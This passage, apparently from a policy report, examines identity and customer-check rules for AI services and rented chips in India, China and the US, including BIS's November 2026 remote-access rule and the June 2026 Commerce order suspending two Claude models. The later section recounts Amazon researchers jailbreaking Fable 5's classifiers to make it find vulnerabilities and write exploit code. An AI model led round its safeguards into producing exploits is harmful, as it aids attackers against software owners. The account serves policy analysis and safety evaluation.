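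No prosecution of a cloud or VPN company for failing to keep these customer records seems to have become public by December 2026. CERT-In still treats the directions as in force. Its June 2026 guidelines on AI-driven security threats repeat the duty to report cyber incidents within six hours, according to Mondaq's *Data Privacy, AI, And Technology Newsletter* (2026).

A chip-rental company can't leave India as easily as the VPN companies did. Moving a data centre full of AI chips costs much more than moving a few servers to Singapore, and some customers need their data to stay in India. But customers who dislike the form can rent chips in another country. CERT-In has little practical power over a provider with no staff or machines in India, although the FAQs say the directions apply to "any entity whatsoever".

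### China's real-name rules

China built its AI rules on an existing identity system. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires companies that provide internet access, messaging or online publishing to obtain users' real identities and to refuse anyone who won't give them. In December 2022, a law against telecom and online fraud explicitly extended this requirement to cloud services and server hosting.

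China applied the real-name duty to AI-generated content through the Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services, which took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" includes chatbots and text generation as well as faked video. Under Article 9, providers must verify users by a mobile number, an identity card number, a company's registration code or the national online identity service. Providers may not let unverified users publish information. This restriction is narrower than a ban on unverified use, since a person can generate text without publishing it.

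China's April 2023 draft rules for generative AI would have closed that gap by requiring providers to obtain real identity information from users. The final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, omit this requirement. They also prohibit providers from collecting unnecessary personal information. Providers' duty to identify chatbot users therefore comes mostly from the earlier rules.

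The usual check is a code sent to a mobile phone. This works because Chinese phone companies must identify whoever buys a number, and since December 2019 they have had to scan the buyer's face when selling one in a shop. The AI company needs to hold only the number, and the police can get the buyer's name from the phone company. However, the check doesn't confirm who is holding the phone. The 2022 fraud law bans people from illegally selling, renting or lending phone cards and online accounts, which suggests that many people were doing so.

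The rules changed in several ways in 2025 and 2026:

- From 15 July 2025, people could register with a state-run identity service and receive a number and certificate to use on websites. Joining is voluntary, and a site that accepts the certificate generally can't also demand the person's name and identity number. Companies learn less about their users this way. But critics of the 2024 draft, among them the Tsinghua University law professor Lao Dongyan, feared that the state would learn more about what people do online.
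- From 1 September 2025, AI providers had to put a hidden label in the files they generate, with the provider's name or code and a number for the content. If a user asks for a file without the visible label, the provider must keep a record of who received it for at least six months.
- Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. They raised many of its penalties and added a provision on AI, and they kept the real-name duty.

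None of these rules requires users to declare a purpose. Chinese regulators rely on observed use instead. The deep-synthesis rules require providers to review users' inputs and the system's outputs, and the generative AI measures require them to act against illegal use and report it. A company that rents out chips couldn't review use this way, because it doesn't normally see its customers' data.

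### Tracing an attack and preventing one

Suppose someone attacks an Indian hospital from a rented server. The hospital's logs show an IP address and a time. CERT-In asks the provider who had that address then, and the provider returns a name, a telephone number and the address used at sign-up. IP addresses change hands, so the match depends on accurate clocks, and CERT-In's directions require everyone they cover to synchronise their clocks to a common standard. After six months the provider may have deleted its logs of the server's activity, but it should still have a record of who rented the server.

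An investigator may trace an attack only to a stolen account, to someone who lent an identity for money, or to a VPN company in Singapore that kept no records. If the investigator does find the customer, the recorded purpose helps a little, since someone caught running an attack would have trouble explaining a declaration of medical research. The declaration wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the directions don't require the provider to check it against anything.

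Investigators in China can trace a post, or the hidden label in a file, to an account and then to a phone number and a person. Users can remove the label, and they can avoid the identity check by running a downloadable model on their own computer or using a foreign service. In May 2023 police in Gansu province announced that they had detained a man surnamed Hong for using ChatGPT to write false reports of a deadly train crash. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so the real-name check on AI services could not have stopped him. The police found him through the accounts that had posted the story on a Chinese blogging platform, after thousands of people had read it.

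No one appears to have published an evaluation of whether either country's identity rules have reduced attacks or other misuse, or of how many honest customers they have shut out. India could have learned something by counting, for example, how often CERT-In asked for a customer's record and how often the name in it was real. The US proposal would have made providers count failed identity checks, but the Indian directions don't require any counts.

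## The November 2026 US rule on renting AI chips abroad

India and China put their duties on the company that serves the cloud customer. The US rule of November 2026 starts with the company that sells chips to the data centre and may never deal with the customer. It does so because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has legal power over exports, and since 2009 it had told cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export.

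### How Chinese companies came to rent chips they couldn't buy

The 2009 advice was a reply to a company that had asked how export rules applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) reasoned that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the user, so the service fell outside the regulations and the provider didn't have to ask about a customer's nationality. However, a provider needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly help certain missile programmes, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists further opinions from 2011 and 2014.

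The advice became much more important after October 2022, when the United States began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to chips going to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. A Chinese company could no longer have chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore without a licence, but it could apparently still rent them from somebody else's data centre there.

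According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. IAPS cites reports that Chinese companies could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase China's total access to advanced AI computing by about 60 percent. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to an article on the rule in National Law Review (2026).

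Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes an earlier BIS policy statement, issued in May 2025, about supplying chips to cloud companies that trained models for Chinese firms. BIS called this a red flag for possible military-intelligence or weapons use but did not announce a general ban on the rentals.

### What the rule requires

BIS released the rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. As an interim final rule, it applies while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. In its announcement, BIS said the rule was written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, and at their direction. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual attribution as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

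The main provision is a new section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides or will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to covered companies. A covered company has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS considers applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions don't apply.

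If a data centre starts serving covered companies above the threshold after the chips are delivered, BIS treats the change as a new transfer and requires authorisation. According to WilmerHale, this applies to whoever holds the chips, even an operator that had no part in importing them. American companies running data centres abroad are not exempt. The seller must also warn the buyer about these later duties, according to National Law Review.

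Data centres that were already serving covered companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one may "face future export restrictions", in wording quoted by Morrison Foerster. This is a serious threat to a business that must keep buying new chips. It is also rather vague, and WilmerHale points out that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift.

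A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller sends BIS a monthly report. The report lists the parties, their ultimate parents and any additional end users, along with the type, number and TPP of the chips. These reports will give BIS a regular count of the hardware in these countries, but they don't cover how it is used.

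### Counting to 12 million

A chip's TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps it can perform each second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 494.75 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 15,832. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so its TPP is the same.

Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 757 H100s stay below the threshold and 758 cross it. National Law Review worked out approximate figures for other hardware:

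| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to cross the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Four GB200 racks come to about 10.4 million TPP and five to about 13 million, which is small for a modern data centre. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule formally rescinds, would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

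BIS adds up the access that all covered companies receive at a data centre. Ten Chinese customers with 80 H100s each would together have 12.7 million TPP, although none of them comes close to the threshold alone. An operator that wants to stay below the threshold therefore has to find out where even its small customers are headquartered.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold caps the size of a cluster, which affects how quickly a company can train a model. But it seems to take no account of how long a customer keeps the chips. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays under the threshold, while one that rents 800 for a weekend exceeds it. Running at full speed for the year, the 700 chips could perform about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk.

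Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading one customer's chips over several sites, because BIS also counts "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a single whole. A digital link is enough for sites to count as linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping computing for covered customers separate.

Renting from unrelated companies is harder to prevent. A Chinese firm could rent 700 H100s from each of five operators in five countries, and each operator would truthfully report that it was below the threshold. If the firm then connected the five sites to train one model, they might become linked data centres, and the operators might not know.

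### The customer's customer

Whether a chip seller needs a licence depends on what it knows, so BIS has set out how a seller can show that it didn't know. The seller must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must cover whether any customer is directly or indirectly owned or controlled by someone in a covered country. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller knew about the restricted use, unless the seller resolves the problem before shipping.

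Suppose Tarn Imaging, the fictional British start-up with the X-ray project, decides to rent its 1,000 H100s from a data centre in Malaysia. The data centre has to buy the chips first. The seller asks who will use them, and the data centre asks Tarn who owns the company. Tarn's venture fund still won't name its investors, so the data centre can't tell the seller whether any of them is Chinese.

Tarn's 1,000 chips come to 15.8 million TPP, so the answer matters. The seller could ask for better evidence, perhaps a letter from the fund's lawyers, or apply for a licence and wait. The data centre could also drop Tarn and find a customer with simpler ownership, which would probably be quickest.

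If Tarn wanted only 500 chips, which come to 7.9 million TPP, the data centre might have a simpler option. If it could show that none of its other customers was a covered company, it would stay under the threshold even if Tarn turned out to be Chinese. Sellers could presumably accept this argument, which would spare many small customers from having to explain every shareholder. However, the rule's wording about checking "any" customer may make sellers reluctant to rely on it.

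The ownership check also covers more than the licence test, which depends only on where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. The check covers any direct or indirect ownership or control, and the wording that National Law Review quotes sets no minimum share, whereas the 2024 cloud proposal used 25 percent. A Chinese investor with a 3 percent interest in Tarn wouldn't make Tarn a covered company, but the data centre might still have to report the investment. BIS wanted to catch companies that restructure or spin off a subsidiary to avoid the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) concludes that sellers may have to consider who controls a customer as well as who owns it.

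Even after this work, the seller may have little more than Tarn's own statement. The data centre can pass on the form it collected from Tarn, but that doesn't make the form more accurate. The seller and the data centre would also both lose a sale if the answer were bad. A front company with a plausible Singaporean director could get through, and the seller would have a file to show that it didn't know. The main improvement is that sellers can no longer protect themselves by not asking.

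#### Customers who serve other customers

The rule also covers companies in China that never rent chips themselves. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's explanation of three such cases, in which the data centre's customer trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in that training, or provides models to a Chinese company. BIS calls these "SI models". The government has called AI "super intelligence" since a presidential order in September, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

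The third case involves hosted models. A Singaporean company might rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to run a chatbot and sell access to 50 businesses, one of them Chinese. It isn't clear whether all 1,000 chips would count towards the threshold or only the fraction that answers the Chinese business's requests. Counting only the fraction seems more sensible, since the threshold concerns the amount of access, but the chip seller would then need usage figures from a company two steps away.

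#### The January 2026 rule on H200 sales

BIS had already required checks on remote users in another rule, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to buyers in China under certain conditions. In the Federal Register version, the buyer must use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

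To screen its remote users, the buyer must first identify them. But this condition alone doesn't require the buyer to send their names to BIS, so a BIS officer who wanted to test the screening would have to get the records from a company in China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that the H200 policy "creates ambiguity and enforcement challenges".

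### Recommender systems and declared use

Chinese companies run shopping and video apps in many countries, and these apps use AI chips to choose what each person sees next. Under a BIS exception for this work, a data centre can provide any amount of computing to a covered company if the company uses it only for a "commercial recommender system" and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

To qualify for the exception, the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. According to Holland & Knight, it may work from users' behaviour, past transactions and the features of the items. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify, so a shopping app could use the exception to decide which shoes to show someone, but not to write the description of the shoes.

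Whether a Chinese company renting 1,000 chips needs a licence depends on what it says it will run on them. The exporter files the report but must get the facts from the data centre, which must get them from the customer. WilmerHale and Holland & Knight both describe the filing, but neither describes any test of whether it is true.

It is easiest to check whether the customer has an app that needs recommendations. App stores and market-research firms can show roughly how many people use it. This check would catch a shell company with no product, but if ByteDance used some of its recommender chips to train a language model, the check would miss it because ByteDance does have enormously popular apps.

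The data centre could compare the claim with its own records. A deployed recommender answers a constant stream of short requests from users, and its workload rises and falls with the time of day. The kind of workload classifier that Heim and colleagues proposed could probably distinguish this pattern from the steady load of a training run.

Companies also have to train their recommenders. Some newer recommenders use the transformer, the same basic design as a language model, so training one would look much more like the activity BIS wants to prevent. A customer could then claim that a month of suspicious activity was an update to its recommender, and the data centre couldn't refute this from traffic and power records.

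The claim that the chips run a recommender "exclusively" is easy to disprove in principle, since one chatbot on the chips is enough. But confirming it requires checking all the chips all the time. Fewer people shop at night, so the company has a good reason to use its idle chips for something else then. An inspector who visited in the afternoon would see only a genuine recommender.

Inspecting the system's outputs would settle most cases, because a recommender returns a list of items and a language model returns text. A company that rents out bare chips normally can't see those outputs, but BIS could require customers who want the exception to let the operator or an independent auditor sample them, along with the training code. That seems fair, because the customer is asking for unlimited access to chips that it would otherwise need a licence to use. The sampling would still reveal commercial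 secrets, so some companies might prefer to apply for the licence.

### Did the older rule already forbid it?

In the introduction to the new rule, BIS maintains that the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" in China always covered more than chips that went to Chinese companies. In its reading, the control also applied if a Chinese company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that violated the control under this reading to make a "voluntary self disclosure".

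The two tests can give opposite results. If a data centre with 1,000 H100s rents 600 to a Chinese company, the rented chips provide 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold. But the company uses 60 percent of the data centre's computing, which would violate the old control as BIS now reads it. If a data centre with 10,000 H100s rents 1,000 to the same company, it passes the old test because the company uses 10 percent of the computing, but it fails the new one because the rented chips provide 15.8 million TPP.

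A reasonable legal argument supports BIS's position. The 2009 opinion concerned the service of renting out computers, while the 2023 control concerned the sale of the chips. A seller that ships chips abroad so that a Chinese company can rent them might be exporting them "for" that company, even if the rental isn't an export. The 2009 opinion contains a similar idea. Some computers had left the United States on the condition that nationals of certain countries not use them, even remotely, and BIS thought that the condition still applied when the owner rented them out. It then waived the condition for clouds in which nobody could tell which machine a user was on.

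But the rest of the record makes it hard to believe that companies should have known. The control's example, in the text published by BIS, is a Chinese cloud company operating outside China, which would take delivery of the chips, rather than a Chinese customer of another company's cloud. As late as 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated the control as covering exports to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. It added that genuine data-centre operators didn't have to stop using their chips "until further notice", so an operator who read it in June had little reason to report itself.

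Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". A National Law Review article is openly sarcastic about the news that a prohibition had existed for three years. If a company with Chinese renters discloses its earlier deployments, it gives BIS a list of possible violations under a reading that a court might reject, but if it stays quiet and BIS wins, it will have missed the chance to come forward.

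### Nvidia's limit on Chinese customers

Nvidia had started applying a condition similar to the 50 percent test some months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia wanted operators to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies. The condition applied worldwide but only to new contracts. Nvidia's sales staff reportedly passed it on by word of mouth.

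TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* describes the same limit as a share of revenue. The difference matters because BIS's 50 percent test counts computing power. If Chinese customers pay lower prices for large orders, they could account for 45 percent of an operator's revenue but 55 percent of its computing. Because the policy is unwritten, it is hard to know which share an operator is supposed to measure.

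Neither version would keep a large operator within the new rule. A data centre with 10,000 H100s that gave Chinese customers 49 percent of its capacity would provide them with 77.6 million TPP, more than six times the threshold. One Singapore-based cloud company told the Financial Times that it had trouble finding enough international customers outside America to meet even Nvidia's limit.

Nvidia also cut the number of Asian companies authorised to buy its AI chips by more than half in 2026. The cut shows how much power a chip seller has over its customers when chips are scarce, and why BIS might choose to regulate through the seller. But dropping buyers is much cheaper for Nvidia than investigating them, and some of those it dropped may have had no restricted customers.

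### Megaspeed

On 17 November 2026, two days after the rule's release, the Commerce and Justice departments published a timeline of their investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company with facilities in Malaysia. Commerce opened the case in 2024 after its monitoring of chip sales turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month, and the Justice Department took over what became a criminal investigation.

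Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate. The departments promised to act on any crime that "may have occurred", but their statement doesn't establish that Megaspeed committed one. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* quotes the departments' wider record of 17 defendants charged in six separate chip-smuggling investigations.

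The no-sell list may not have stopped the shipments. *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, from Tom's Hardware, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, received large shipments of chips for another eight months. Nvidia says it had Commerce's permission to supply Megaspeed. If both accounts are right, the seller, the regulator and the criminal investigators disagreed about whether Megaspeed was an acceptable customer.

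Much of the suspicion about Megaspeed concerns chips physically moved into China, which was already illegal without a licence. The kind of customer check the new rule requires might not have helped, because a company that plans to resell the chips can list any customers it likes. Counting the machines would help, because a Malaysian data centre that claims 10,000 H100s and has only 4,000 can't explain the gap with paperwork. A visit would show much less about who uses the remaining 4,000 over the internet.

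### Data centres in the United States, and Congress

A Chinese company can still rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the new rule. Section 744.24 applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, and renting out chips that stay in the United States is neither. The American provider doesn't even have a general duty to find out whether the customer is Chinese, because the 2024 cloud proposal is unfinished. The omission is less reckless than it looks, since American officials can subpoena a provider's records and shut down a machine on US soil, but it is a strange result for a rule about Chinese access to American computing.

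The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS cover both places. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Under the bill, BIS could regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items through the internet or a cloud service, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Senate version has sponsors from both parties, including the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Ron Wyden, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill had not become law when BIS issued its rule. If the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

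BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power, but it then issued the rule without that power. WilmerHale doubts whether existing law supports every part of what BIS has done. The part with the weakest legal basis is probably the duty on an operator that already owns its chips and only takes on a new customer, because no chips move and BIS has to call the change of customer a transfer. The duty on sellers has a stronger basis, since BIS has long required sellers to ask what a buyer will do with a product.

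Nvidia warned chip buyers that the bill could expose both them and Nvidia to legal action, according to a CNBC report cited in Reuters' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access* (2026). Reuters couldn't verify the report.

The two versions of the bill cover different services. The Senate text covers only infrastructure as a service (IaaS). IAPS objects that a Chinese company could train the same model on a managed platform, where the provider supplies the training tools, without being covered by the law, and it recommends adding those platforms. The House text appears to include finished software, and therefore hosted models. Commerce used other powers to restrict foreign nationals' access to two Claude models in June 2026, and the House version would give it a clearer basis for such restrictions.

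Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, is mainly about chip sales. It would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. It would also let trusted American companies send chips to many other countries without individual licences if they met security conditions. Such a company could still rent remote access to those chips to a customer it hadn't checked properly. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026, but it doesn't appear to have become law by December.

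## The June 2026 US order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

Five months before BIS issued its rule on rented chips, the Commerce Department applied export law to AI models themselves. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep two new Claude models from foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans. The order was a private letter to Anthropic, and most public information about it comes from the company and from journalists who saw copies.

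### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work. Only a small group of organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing could use Mythos 5, to defend software against attack.

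Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, or a way around the safeguards, for Fable 5 and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models that night and left its older ones running.

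After talks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes its main terms. Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees, and its own foreign employees could use the model again. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable.

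Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of US organisations. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government over which partners to add, although it no longer needed a licence to add them.

### The wording and the legal basis

The first letter required a licence before Anthropic could export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It also covered "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. US export rules treat such a release as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to provide either model to a French engineer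 in its San Francisco office, just as it did for a customer in Paris.

Lutnick cited two powers. The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations, lets BIS tell a company privately that it needs a licence because a product might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. The second, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

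Neither power fits the order well. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the letter applied equally to a Canadian nurse and a Chinese intelligence officer. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as receiving it. BIS had told cloud companies otherwise since 2009, and the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) takes the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that BIS needed a new law to regulate such use.

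Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the best reply Commerce might make. A foreign lab can train its own model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions, a method called distillation, so access might let it take the technology after all. The essay answers that the regulations already deal with a similar risk. A skilled programmer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States isn't a deemed export. That seems a good answer on deemed exports, though a court might give Commerce more room on national security.

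An American legal-technology company, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. It had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

### Why nationality was so hard to check

The order barred people based on their nationality, which a provider's ordinary records don't contain. A payment card shows which bank issued it and perhaps a billing address. An email address shows almost nothing, and an IP address gives a rough location that a VPN can change. Going by these records, a provider would mistake a French student in Boston with an American bank account for an American, and an American working in Lyon for a French citizen.

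Nationality alone didn't determine whom the order barred, because the export regulations don't count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons. A British citizen with a green card, for example, could have kept using Fable 5. If Anthropic had asked everyone for a passport, it would have wrongly excluded that person, along with the many Americans who have no passport.

Business accounts are even harder to check. The customer may be an American company while the person typing is an Indian engineer on a work visa. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that checking who logs in wouldn't be enough, because internal tools and automated agents also send requests to the models. A foreign employee might use Fable 5 without knowing it.

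#### What Anthropic said it could check

Anthropic has published very little about why it disabled the models for all customers. In its 12 June statement, it said it had to do so "to ensure compliance" and didn't mention checking nationality. On 30 June, it explained that the order had taken effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Others had given that explanation earlier. The Next Web (2026) reported as fact on 24 June that Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time. Judging by what Anthropic had published, this was an inference at the time, though it matched the company's later account. Mayer Brown went further and wrote that Anthropic had announced it was "not technically feasible" to block only foreigners at short notice, but Anthropic's statement of 12 June contains no such claim.

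The difference matters because Anthropic might have been able to verify some customers within a week, even if it had "no reliable way in real time" to do so. The company already asked for identity documents in some cases, but it hasn't said how many users' nationalities it knew or whether it considered restoring access for those users first.

Declarations could probably have worked for business customers. American employers must record whether each new employee is a citizen, a permanent resident or a foreigner with permission to work. Anthropic could have asked companies to declare, based on those records, that only permitted staff would use the models. The Glasswing partners would have been the easiest place to start, since there were few of them and Anthropic knew who they were. But Anthropic could not have arranged this in 90 minutes on a Friday evening. Lutnick's letter also threatened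 the company with criminal and civil penalties, so it had good reason not to rely on a box that users ticked themselves.

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, so checking customers wouldn't have been enough to comply. The company hasn't said whether it could have run the models without those employees.

Commerce's second letter avoided the problem for Mythos 5 by replacing the test of each user's nationality with a list of approved organisations, whose foreign employees could also use the model. Anthropic can check an organisation against a list in minutes. Officials had the harder job of deciding which organisations to list, and they haven't published how they decided.

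### Was the restriction justified?

The government has said little publicly to justify the order. In his letter, Lutnick cited the danger that military-intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would get the models, but he gave no evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. When members asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, he replied, "It wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of Commerce that tests AI models. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, didn't have to approve the letter.

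A stronger case rests on Anthropic's own claims. The company says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model behind a set of filters. Anthropic also concedes that it probably can't make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. An official who knew this had reason to worry on hearing that Amazon had got past the filters within days of the release. According to Axios, the administration also says that Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

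The security experts who objected mostly argued about what Amazon had found. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the order. It had just over 40 signatures that evening and more than 100 when the Associated Press published *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) two days later. The signatories wrote that models of this class are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, according to SC Media. In their view, the jailbreak only let people review code for security flaws, which defenders do every day and which other models, including a freely available Chinese one, could do as well. They thought taking Fable 5 away would therefore hurt rule-abiding defenders more than attackers.

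Anthropic's tests support them on this point. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Stamos also reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those that other public models present. Commerce hasn't published an evaluation that shows otherwise.

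The critics seem to be right about this jailbreak, but they haven't shown that the next one will be equally harmless. A "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of attacks at once, would expose whatever Mythos 5 can do, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one for some model. If someone found one for Fable 5, a rapid shutdown might well be the right response.

Anthropic fixed the reported problem with a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. It promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, joint research and work on a common industry standard. None of these published commitments involves finding out who its customers are or where they come from.

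Better customer records would have made the order less disruptive, but they would not have settled the argument over the restriction, because they had no bearing on whether the jailbreak was dangerous. If Anthropic had held a verified nationality for every user on 12 June, it could have left Fable 5 on for Americans, sparing many people the shutdown. Legion LegalTech's staff in Canada would still have lost access, for a reason that most outside experts thought was mistaken. Any American criminal who knew Amazon's jailbreak technique could have kept using it, and so could a foreign spy with a stolen American account.

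Even if the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, Anthropic would have had no quick way to separate foreigners from Americans. But it would have been odd to want to separate them, because a jailbreak that serious would be a reason to withdraw the model from everyone until Anthropic fixed it, which is what accidentally happened.

### The approved customers of GPT-5.6 Sol

On the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers. Two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity and the other of science policy, had asked for the limit, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The government wanted time to test the model's security before its public release.

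Accounts differ on who chose the customers. In a memo quoted by The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI was more careful in public, describing "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government" in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The company told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that it sent names and the government gave feedback. Nobody has published the criteria, what officials learned about a customer beyond its name, or whether they turned anyone down.

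With 20 customers, company names may be enough, because officials can look up each company and ask OpenAI about the doubtful ones. But officials learn little from a name about which employees will use the model or for what, and the method would not work with thousands of customers.

OpenAI accepted the limit as the fastest route to a general release, but objected to this kind of approval becoming the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and network defenders. The preview lasted 13 days. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July.

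A White House official then denied that there had been any approval, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. An executive order of 2 June does rule out compulsory licensing of new models. But OpenAI agreed to the limit while Fable 5 was still offline, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. A company could reasonably see a request made in those conditions as close to an order.

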